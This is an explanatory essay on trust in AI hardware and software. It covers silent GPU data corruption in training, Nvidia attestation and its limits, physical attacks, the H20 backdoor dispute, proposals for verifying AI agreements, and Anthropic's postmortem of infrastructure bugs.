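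ByteDance found 25 per cent of its confirmed cases before deployment, 25 per cent in the first two months of use, another 10 per cent within six months, and 40 per cent around a year after deployment. Zheng and colleagues attribute this pattern to ageing. Once a GPU had begun to make errors, it usually made more of them over time, and the manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance in the arithmetic circuits. These findings are good evidence that at least some of the GPUs had worn out. The dates alone are weaker evidence, because a fault may begin long before anyone finds it. A GPU that miscalculates only for certain numbers could have been defective from the start, with no visible errors until a model produced those numbers.

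Alibaba found 90 per cent of its faulty processors before use, while ByteDance found only 25 per cent. The difference may arise because GPUs run at full load for months and so wear out faster than CPUs. ByteDance may also have tested less rigorously before deployment, or searched more thoroughly afterwards.

### Finding the fault by repeating the work

ByteDance's engineers find a defective GPU by repeating exactly the work that went wrong and comparing the results with those of healthy GPUs. The results have to match bit for bit, which normally doesn't happen even among healthy GPUs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 is rounded to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 is rounded to 1,010. GPUs add many numbers in parallel,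 in an order that can change from run to run, and a failed network card can also change the order.

ByteDance therefore uses deterministic training, which fixes the order of additions and messages, the choice of algorithms and the sequences of random numbers. It does this in normal training as well as in replays, so that a replay runs the same operations as the original run. Zheng and colleagues report that this changes the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent and cuts debugging time by 70 per cent.

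When training goes wrong, SDCHunter divides the cluster into two halves and restarts both from a recent checkpoint with the same data. Wherever one stage of the model passes data to the next, it computes a hash, a short value that almost certainly changes if the data does. If the hashes from the two halves differ, one half contains a faulty GPU. Two results aren't enough to tell which half is wrong, so a third set of machines repeats the work. Engineers then remove the suspect group, and training resumes within an hour.

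SDCHunter next repeats the failed step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, and compares all the intermediate results. The GPU that produced the first difference is the defective one. Checking results this closely on the whole cluster would slow training about sevenfold. Close measurement can also hide a fault. Two of the defective GPUs made fewer errors when engineers recorded more data on them, perhaps because the extra work changed the timing.

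By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper, the system had resolved 40 incidents, and engineers needed less than an hour to find a defective GPU instead of several days. However, the search begins only after somebody notices a problem, and it succeeds only if the fault occurs again. Some of the defective GPUs gave a wrong result in every replay, and others in as few as one replay in 100 million. A GPU that fails so rarely could spoil one training step and then pass every replay that engineers have time to run.

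Meta describes a method in which spare machines repeat randomly chosen training steps, and training stops if their results differ from the originals. The method doesn't depend on visible symptoms, so it could catch errors that leave the loss unchanged, but it requires extra hardware and much more data traffic.

### Training on faulty machines

Many wrong numbers do no harm, because training involves much averaging and rounding, and later steps can correct errors from earlier ones. Meta nonetheless considers this resilience inadequate in most realistic cases.

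Ma and colleagues, who work at Harvard and Amazon, studied the question on real faulty hardware. A cloud company lent them 15 machines that had failed its tests because of silent data corruption (SDC). They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using deterministic software. All 15 healthy machines in the study gave identical results, so any difference on a faulty machine had to come from its fault.

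In one experiment, researchers copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after each step so that errors could not build up. Even on the worst machine, the error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1 per cent of the gradients' size. The researchers then trained models from scratch and let the errors accumulate. The loss stayed almost identical on all the machines, but the faulty machines' weights slowly moved away from those of the healthy machine.

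One faulty machine made no errors until step 450, and then its weights quickly began to drift too. On most machines, the speed of the drift depended little on how often the machine miscalculated. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly sends training down a different path, and that training itself then widens the gap. Monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed the errors or the drift.

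Training on a faulty machine can change a model's weights without making the model worse. The researchers also further trained Mistral-7B, a finished model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Models from most of the faulty machines did about as well as the model from the healthy machine. Changing the order of the training data changed the answers at least as much as using these faulty machines did.

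On a set of questions called CosmosQA, however, the loss jumped on three of the faulty machines. On two of them it came back down, and their models answered 90.32 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.79 per cent for the healthy machine's model. On the third, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model got every question wrong. Guessing would have produced some right answers, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable ones. The same machine produced normal models for other sets of questions.

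Each model trained entirely on one faulty machine, so these results may not apply to large clusters, where healthy machines would dilute the errors. The runs were also short, so harm that takes longer to appear may not have shown up. The cloud company's tests had caught all 15 machines, so the sample probably includes few faults of the kind that ByteDance's standard tests missed.

### Training with simulated faults

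Faulty chips are rare and each is different, so other researchers add errors on purpose while training models on healthy GPUs. Tyagi and colleagues, several of whom work at NVIDIA, had access to the RTL of its H100 GPU. They simulated wires stuck at 0 or 1 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong results. They then reproduced such patterns on one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 complete training runs with two small language models.

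Depending on the model and the number format, 57 to 76 per cent of the runs ended with a model whose measured quality was within 1 per cent of normal. The results for the smaller model were as follows, with the second column calculated by subtraction:

| Number format | Within 1% of normal | Finished, but quality changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
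| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because the models that survived were almost never worse than normal. A company that mainly wanted to avoid crashes would choose FP16. But engineers can see from a crash that something is wrong, whereas they may put a slightly damaged model into use without noticing.

Errors in up to 1 per cent of steps did not measurably affect the models' quality, but errors in 5 per cent began to harm it. Faults that started early in training did more damage than later ones. Some models with normal quality scores did worse on two language tests, although ordinary variation between training runs might explain part of this.

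Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on one GPU. In one set of runs, they varied how often this happened:

| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

The effect also depended on which bit they flipped. Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent, which sets the size. Flipping the last digit bit in the BF16 format changes 3 to about 3.016, and such flips had no noticeable effect. The smallest change that measurably raised the loss came from flipping an exponent bit that multiplies or divides a number by 256, which turns 3 into 768. Flips in higher exponent bits led to "not a number" (NaN), a marker for invalid results. Almost any calculation that uses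 a NaN produces another, so a single NaN can ruin a whole training step.

The researchers could repair most of the damage. Their program repeats the latest training step whenever the size of the weight updates suddenly jumps. In longer runs with their smallest model, faults raised the loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the suspicious steps brought it back to 3.50. The check slowed training by about 1 per cent. However, the researchers switched the simulated fault off during each repetition. A GPU that always gets the same calculation wrong, as some of ByteDance's did, would make the same mistake when the step was repeated.

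The two teams disagree about which errors are most dangerous. Altenbernd and colleagues saw lasting harm almost only from faults in the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass also did serious damage, while faults in the weight gradients did little. The number of GPUs explains part of the difference. Averaging across 16 GPUs reduces an error in one GPU's weight gradients to a sixteenth, but with a single GPU the error has its full effect. The teams may disagree about the forward pass because Tyagi and colleagues often corrupted groups of neighbouring results instead of single inputs.

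Both teams report more encouraging results than Meta, since most of their runs survived and rare errors disappeared. But the largest model in either study has 1.3 billion weights, about 1/300 as many as Llama 3 405B. Harmful faults, though a minority, can also do more damage at Meta, where a single one can waste weeks of work by thousands of GPUs.

### How simulated faults may differ from real ones

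Real faults probably don't often flip just one bit, though imitating them this way is convenient. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a data-centre GPU gate by gate. It held one wire at a time at 0 or 1 while the simulated GPU ran 63 short programs, and collected about 600 million wrong values. About half were zeros, 1 per cent were NaNs or infinities, and the rest were ordinary-looking numbers. Of these ordinary-looking numbers, fewer than 40 per cent differed from the right answer in only one bit. Exponent bits were the least likely to change.

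A program that checks only for NaNs and infinities would therefore miss about 99 per cent of such values when they first appear, though some could produce a NaN later. The exponent flips that Altenbernd and colleagues studied also seem to be unusually harmful. But a real fault can spoil many values at once. Tung and colleagues found that faults in the circuits that schedule the GPU's work often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of the output of one of its processing units.

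The large share of zeros may be partly due to how the researchers set up their test. The memory for the results started out filled with zeros, so a zero remained wherever a fault stopped a calculation. During training, the same memory might still contain numbers from an earlier calculation. A fault would then leave those numbers in place, and they look more plausible than zeros and are harder to notice.

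Neither NVIDIA study simulated slow circuits directly. Tyagi and colleagues imitated faults that come and go by switching errors on at random. This can reproduce how often a fault occurs on average, but not which data trigger it. The slow adder fails for the same few sums every time. The fault would do no harm to a model that never needed those sums, but if a model often needed them, the errors might all push its weights in one direction instead of averaging out.

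The machines that Ma and colleagues tested made errors at an uneven rate. Some made none for long stretches and then many at once. On two others, the error rate peaked in the first few steps, probably because starting a training run puts extra load on the machine. Researchers could learn more by testing more real faulty chips, but these are hard to get. Ma and colleagues had their 15 machines only until the cloud company repaired them and put them back into use.

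## What is needed to trust AI hardware

ByteDance and Meta can test their own chips whenever they like. A company that rents GPUs, or a government that wants to check another government's data centre, has to rely on machines that someone else controls. Suppose the operator of such a machine says, "This accelerator ran only the approved program." Anyone who relies on that claim has to believe at least five other things:

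| What must hold | How it could fail | Who can check it today |
|---|---|---|
| The design is sound | A rare input switches off memory protection | The maker, in part; outsiders, if the design is open |
| The chip matches the design | The foundry adds a circuit | Anyone with the layout, by destroying some chips |
| The firmware is the measured version | The operator loads an old version with a known flaw | The customer, using the maker's list of versions |
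| The signing key is secret | A thief signs false reports | The maker, in part; outsiders seldom learn of a theft |
| Nobody has tampered with the machine | Someone attaches a device to the memory | Whoever guards the building |

The five conditions are not independent. If they were, a customer who was 95 per cent sure of each could be only 77 per cent sure of them all (0.95⁵). Nvidia designs its GPUs, writes their firmware, publishes the list of correct versions and issues the keys, so a customer who trusts Nvidia can accept most of the table at once, while a government that distrusts Nvidia has independent evidence for very little of it.

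*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) sets out the trust assumptions for a system in which people rent computers from strangers. The renter has to trust that Intel's and Nvidia's protections work, that Intel runs its checking service honestly, that the GPU reports its true state, and that nothing leaks except through side channels the vendors have documented. The renter therefore relies on the two chip companies instead of having to trust the computer's owner or its operating system.

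### Attestation on an Nvidia GPU, step by step

Confidential computing protects programs and data while a computer is using them, even from the computer's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines two of its guarantees. Confidentiality means the hardware encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the owner's software never has. Integrity means the hardware detects if someone corrupts the memory, rearranges it or restores old contents. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, which sends work to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

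Before sending anything secret, the virtual machine asks for an attestation, a signed statement by the GPU about its identity and the software it is running. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out the procedure for Nvidia's H100:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, permanent code inside it checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware. Each piece then checks the next before it runs.
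3. The GPU combines its secret key with hashes of the firmware to make a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware would give a different key.
4. The virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates that links the attestation key to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, because a corrupted driver could supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the others.
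5. The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU puts the number into a report and signs the report with the attestation key.
6. The report contains 64 records with hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings. The virtual machine downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct values and compares them.
7. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

*EnclaveX* (2026) also describes the exchange in the fifth step. Because the number is new each time, an operator can't record a good report, change the firmware and then resend the old report. After the exchange, the GPU's memory is closed to the rest of the machine, and the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt or sign what they send each other. They use 44 keys, 32 of them for bulk copies of data.

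If the hashes match, the customer knows the firmware is a version on Nvidia's list. A match doesn't rule out bugs or hidden functions in that version, because Nvidia would list a faulty version the same way as a good one.

The GPU's report also doesn't identify the AI program, which the virtual machine sends to the GPU later. To check that this program is the approved one, the customer needs a second report, in which the CPU signs a hash of the software that the virtual machine started with. The customer must also know that this software never sends the GPU any other program. If the software includes a general-purpose system that accepts new programs over the network, both reports can be correct even though the operator's claim is false.

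A single report also can't show that the machine runs only approved firmware, since it describes the machine at one moment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest ways to cover the time between reports. A counter in the chip could count the clock cycles that the chip runs without approved firmware, or the verifier could ask for reports at random times. Existing counters of this kind would be part of the design that the verifier has to trust.

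Scale makes large training runs harder to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) describes attestation as better suited to checking single GPUs than whole frontier training runs. That is already partly out of date, because Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested Nvidia's B300 and found that a customer could use several GPUs in one server confidentially, with fast links between them. The customer could check the CPU, the state of each GPU and whether the links seemed healthy, but could not get signed evidence about the software that controls the switches between the GPUs or about the routes it had set. Yin and Wang did not test the network between servers. A claim about a run on 16,000 GPUs would cover 2,000 eight-GPU servers and the network connecting them, so most of that system would be outside what they tested.

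Operators also have a reason to leave these protections off, because they slow the system down. Yin and Wang, who work for a confidential computing company, found that with the protections on, the B300 did arithmetic at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed, but a complete language-model service lost 13 to 27 per cent of its throughput. The speed of copying data from the CPU to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Software changes recovered much of the loss. These are single measurements on hardware borrowed for a short time, but the gap between arithmetic and copying is too large to be due to chance.

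### What outsiders could establish about the closed design

Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to infer how the H100's protections work because Nvidia publishes only general descriptions and keeps most of the firmware and software closed. They added logging to the open parts of Nvidia's driver, watched the closed parts from outside, and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents.

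The sources sometimes conflict. According to a talk at Nvidia's own conference, one of the GPU's security processors handles attestation, but according to the patents, a different one does. The researchers could not tell for certain which was right. They argue that the answer does not affect security because both processors are inside the part of the GPU that users already trust. This is reasonable for a user who trusts the whole GPU, but the answer would matter to an inspector who wanted to examine only the circuit that produces the reports.

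To see what the machine's owner can still reach, the researchers read all 4,194,304 positions in one of the GPU's register areas. In normal mode, about 8 per cent returned a value other than zero or an error code. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or 0.02 per cent, so the firewall clearly blocks most of what was readable. But Nvidia does not document what these remaining positions are for, and the researchers asked it to explain why they need to stay open. They may be harmless, but Apple's undocumented registers also looked unremarkable until attackers used them.

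They then examined six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. Nvidia encrypts management commands but leaves the bookkeeping data for their queue readable. The machine's owner can therefore see when commands run, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The signals sent to the driver when the GPU has finished erasing old data are also unprotected. These findings don't show an attacker running their own program on the GPU. The researchers reported them to Nvidia, which may since have changed some of these details.

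The sixth route is used by CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on its GPUs. It carries the customer's data and program, so it matters most for the claim that the GPU ran only the approved program. It is also the route the researchers could not check, because the software at the customer's end is closed. They could only reason about how Nvidia should have protected it. Someone at Nvidia presumably knows how it is protected, so the obstacle is secrecy rather than complexity.

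### What physical access changes

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack on the processors that host confidential virtual machines. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, someone with physical access to a server can use it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including the keys that sign attestations. The equipment costs less than $1,000. The attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the confidential virtual machine, so an operator could run AI workloads without the protections the customer believes are in place.

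Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research does not change this position. Elsewhere Intel states that the memory encryption in question gives limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access, and no protection against changed or replayed data. Customers may not have understood this. Even Gu and colleagues, who specialise in the subject, write that confidential computing assumes an attacker may have physical access to the host.

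The exclusion makes some sense for an ordinary cloud service. The provider locks its buildings and depends on its customers' trust, so the main dangers are hackers and the occasional dishonest employee. The exclusion makes much less sense for compliance verification, which means checking that an organisation or state uses AI hardware as it has promised. The party being checked owns the building, employs the guards and can spend months tampering with the machines.

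Someone who steals a machine's key can use it on any computer to sign false reports, and the signatures will be valid. The manufacturer can revoke the key, but only after learning of the theft. Attestation is therefore good evidence when the operator can change only software, but it needs support from seals, cameras or inspectors when the operator has unsupervised access to the hardware.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

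On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an accelerator it sold in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

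The regulator's stated grounds, quoted by TRT World (2025), were that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for location and remote shutdown. Neither is a test of an H20. The lawmakers were describing what they wanted, and the experts may have meant technology that Nvidia was able to build rather than technology it had built.

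Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News. The denial is some evidence, because Nvidia would lose a great deal if someone proved it false. But Nvidia also had an interest in reassuring Chinese buyers, since the US government had allowed it to resume H20 sales two weeks earlier. The statement could also be wrong without anyone at Nvidia lying, if a debugging circuit turned out to bypass some protection, as Apple's did.

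Later events have been about trade and do not show what is in the H20. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it could still ship to China under licence, and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country. It had nevertheless earned 2.4 billion dollars there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

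The regulator could prove that the H20 has a backdoor by publishing a command that makes an ordinary H20 shut down or reveal its location, provided that laboratories in other countries repeated the result on chips they had bought themselves. Failed attempts to find such a command would be much weaker evidence that no backdoor exists, because testers sending random commands would almost never hit on a secret 128-bit one.

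To show that a backdoor is unlikely, Nvidia would have to let inspectors study the RTL and the layout, compare the layout with chips taken from normal shipments, and rebuild the firmware from its source code to check whether it matches the file Nvidia distributes. Nvidia has commercial reasons to refuse, and showing its designs to a Chinese regulator might also cause trouble with the American government.

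Even a perfect inspection would apply only to the firmware that the inspectors saw. A company that signs its chips' firmware can write an update that reports a chip's location or stops it from working. Most makers of modern processors have this power, and it is no secret. So even if the H20 contains no backdoor, as Nvidia says, the regulator is right to worry about what a future update might do. Chinese owners can reduce both risks by keeping the chips on an isolated network and refusing updates, but they would then miss security fixes.

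### Checking where a chip is

The tracking that worried the regulator may soon have a basis in American law. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. In early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill. Eastland notes that Congress still had to pass that bill, but has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

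Reports differ on what the Chip Security Act would require. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) says that chipmakers would have to track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which is based on a release from a House committee that supports the act, also describes mandatory location checks. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says that the version approved in March did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and would accept some existing business practices as security measures. These accounts may be compatible if companies can check locations through records and visits. The final text was not yet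 public when Eastland wrote.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation doesn't show where a GPU is. One way to check the location is to time the chip's replies. A server at a known place sends a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

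Network timing is better at disproving a claimed location than at finding the true one, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* uses it to disprove claims. It can show that a chip is near Singapore, for example, but not that it is in the building its owner claims. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because a smuggler who extracted it could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place. Even a correct location does not show which program the chip is running.

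### Proposals for verifying agreements on AI

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a forbidden computation from a permitted one. Several groups have therefore proposed building checks into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would produce trustworthy measurements of a workload's size or running time without revealing the customer's data. A more ambitious proposal, FlexHEG, would use programmable devices to enforce agreed rules by blocking forbidden operations. *Safety Features* cites an earlier assessment that such mechanisms are possible in principle but may take several years to develop.

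Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months:

- security features inside the AI chips
- devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of activity
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The six layers are designed to work largely independently, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. The security features in current and coming AI chips, which form the first layer, "appear unlikely to be robust", according to the paper, because the same chip has to do the work and check it, and chipmakers prioritize speed. If a flaw were in the hardware, the only remedy might be new chips. Replacing 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

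The second and third layers use separate devices, which both sides could design together and take apart. With power meters, the verifier can compare the computing done with the work declared. For example, 10,000 chips running for 1,000 hours provide 10 million chip-hours. If the operator's declared work needs only 9 million, and the meters show that the chips were busy throughout, the operator has to explain what the other million were for. This check depends on the 9 million estimate, which an operator could inflate by declaring a wasteful program and secretly running an efficient one. Baker and colleagues list estimating how much power and time a workload should need among the unsolved problems.

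The traffic between chips is also hard to record because there is so much of it. At 100 gigabytes per second, a single connection would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so the devices could keep only samples. Nobody yet knows how to verify from samples that a cluster ran only the program its operator declared.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this work is at an early stage. Their working paper draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and has not been formally peer reviewed. They expect that operators will probably be able to get around the technical layers until much more research is done, and that whistleblower programmes could start soonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which covers similar ground, also calls the field nascent and gives only rough estimates of what is feasible.

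All these checks apply only to chips that the verifier knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that most attention goes to monitoring known chips, although the search for hidden ones is likely to fail first. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15 per cent. Epoch was looking for large sites and used public sources, so governments could probably do better. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only technical feasibility, not legal or political obstacles, and leaves out consumer GPUs.

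### Is full understanding necessary?

Even if a chip is very complicated, a verifier may only need to check the few facts that matter, without understanding the whole accelerator. This is clearly true in the extreme case of cutting the power to a data centre, which is Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort. An inspector can confirm that a chip has no power without knowing anything about its caches.

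It is harder to apply while the chips are running. The verifier can then ignore more of the chip for some claims than for others. Checking the product of two matrices is enough to show that the accelerator multiplied them correctly, but not that it did nothing else. Three methods are meant to do this without a full understanding of the accelerator, and each covers different failures.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
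|---|---|---|
| Small open security chip | The accelerator started with approved firmware | Hidden functions in the accelerator |
| Recomputation on another maker's hardware | The declared work gives the declared results | Extra work and leaked data |
| Random destructive inspection | Few or no chips differ from the layout | Flaws in the layout; tampering after inspection |

A small security chip can hold the signing key and check the accelerator's firmware before it starts. The experts that Baker and colleagues interviewed often recommended a separate region of this kind. Leading AI chips lack one, and Nvidia's GPUs use a processor that also does other jobs. Engineers could realistically produce a complete proof for a small open design, like the one for CHERIoT-Ibex, and several countries could examine the design and make their own copies. Open designs still contain bugs, as MacDonald and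 colleagues found, but outsiders can look for them without the owner's permission. However, the security chip checks only the accelerator's firmware, not its circuits. If the accelerator has a circuit that responds to a secret command whatever firmware is loaded, the security chip's reports will be correct but won't reveal it.

Recomputation avoids the need to trust the accelerator's design. The operator saves the state of the training run at regular intervals, and the verifier picks some intervals at random and repeats them on trusted machines. If those machines use another company's chips, both makes of chip would need the same flaw to produce the same wrong result. A deliberate change by one company is unlikely to appear in the other's chips, but the makers are less independent than they seem, because TSMC manufactures almost all advanced chips. Bit-for-bit replay, which ByteDance uses,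 requires matching hardware and software, so a verifier with different chips has to allow for differences in rounding, and a cheat could hide small changes within that allowance.

The greater weakness is that recomputation checks only the work the operator declares. A cluster could train the approved model correctly, then train a forbidden one at another time, and every repeated step would still match. Baker and colleagues therefore combine recomputation with power measurements. They add that a dishonest operator may be able to invent a training history that passes the test. Nobody has yet shown which extra checks would prevent this.

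Destructive inspection addresses the chip itself. Inspectors choose chips at random and compare them with the layout, much as the researchers in Bochum did, which ruins the chips. If a share p of all chips is altered and the inspectors examine n of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 chips:

- if 1 per cent are altered, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent
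- if 0.01 per cent are altered, the chance is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3 per cent

Inspectors would have to destroy about 30,000 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one in the second case. At 30,000 dollars each, those chips would cost 900 million dollars, compared with 9 million for the 300 in the first case. In a single cluster of 16,000 chips, two altered chips would make up about 0.01 per cent, and inspectors would have to destroy some 12,400 chips to have the same chance of finding at least one of them.

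These figures assume that inspections never miss an altered chip. If they missed half of them, the 95 per cent would fall to 78. The Bochum team did better, but on chips with much larger features than those of a current accelerator. Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could save time by examining several chips at once, each down to a different layer, or by looking only at the security circuits, though this second shortcut would leave the rest of the chip unchecked.

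Whether a sample of 300 is enough therefore depends on how many chips the cheater must alter. A forbidden training run needs many chips. If it required alterations to 1,000 of the 16,000, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. A single altered chip in the right place might be enough to steal a model's weights, and sampling would almost certainly miss it. No sample would help if the hidden function was already in the layout, because every chip would match the layout.

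## What the comparison with chips means for AI software and trained models

A sound, untampered accelerator will still give bad answers if the software running on it is faulty. Engineers write the software that runs an AI model, so it can have bugs like any other program. But training sets the model's weights, and no engineer chooses them one by one, so the comparison with chips fits the software much better than it fits the model.

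### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults in the company's infrastructure.

On 5 August some requests for the model Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers sent many more short requests there, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The system usually kept sending a user to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

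On 25 August engineers applied a wrong setting to servers that use Google's TPUs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities of the possible tokens. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense, so an English answer might contain Thai characters. This fault was the easiest to recognise, and engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

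The last fault involved the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU. When Claude picks a token, its software normally considers only the most likely ones, whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.99. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits because the TPU handles those faster. Suppose the highest probability is 0.4010. The 16-bit format has no number between about 0.4004 and 0.4023, so it stores 0.4004. If one step computes the maximum in 32 bits as 0.4010 and another looks for a 16-bit value at least that high, it finds none, and the software drops the most likely token. The engineers added a workaround before they knew the cause.

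In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the rounding, and removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests it returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Similarly, when Ampere's engineers corrected a mistake in their branch-prediction simulator, they found faults in the chip design that the mistake had concealed.

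### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and a trial on a small group of users. These checks showed little, partly because Claude often recovers from a single wrong token. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes an average. Even if the 0.8 per cent of requests that were misrouted had scored 20 points lower on a test, the overall score would have fallen by only 0.16 points. The score of a model that gets about 70 per cent of 1,000 questions right can easily vary by more than a point by chance. A test that doesn't pass through the same servers as customers' requests can't detect a routing fault. Anthropic now plans to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

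The faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody at first connected them with that day's routine change. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' reports eventually led to the investigation, and their examples helped engineers separate the causes.

This is a company's account of its own mistakes, and it covers only faults that became noticeable. Anthropic is fairly candid, though, and acknowledges that it never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. Once engineers had isolated the faults, they could mostly explain them in ordinary terms, as chip engineers can usually explain an erratum.

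Attestation would not have caught the compiler bug, because the servers were running the program Anthropic meant to run. Recomputation might have caught it, because the same code gave correct results on a CPU. But a verifier would also have needed the random numbers that Claude's software used to choose tokens.

### Silent errors in AI compilers

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 116 cases in which torch.compile, the compiler for the AI framework PyTorch, produced a program that gave wrong results without any error message. Over one year, bugs of this kind made up 57 of the 296 problems that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority. One such bug stopped OLMo, a language model, from training properly.

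In a typical case, a program should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on six successive runs but returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The compiler saves its translation of a program and reuses it if nothing relevant has changed. Here it failed to detect that a counter had changed, and reused an outdated translation. Most existing test tools would miss this bug because they run a program only once, and the first run was correct. The largest group of bugs, 21.6 per cent, arose when a program changed data in place. Two names in a program can refer to the same memory, and if the compiler fails to track this, a change made under one name may not appear under the other. Chip designers must prevent much the same mistake when they rename registers.

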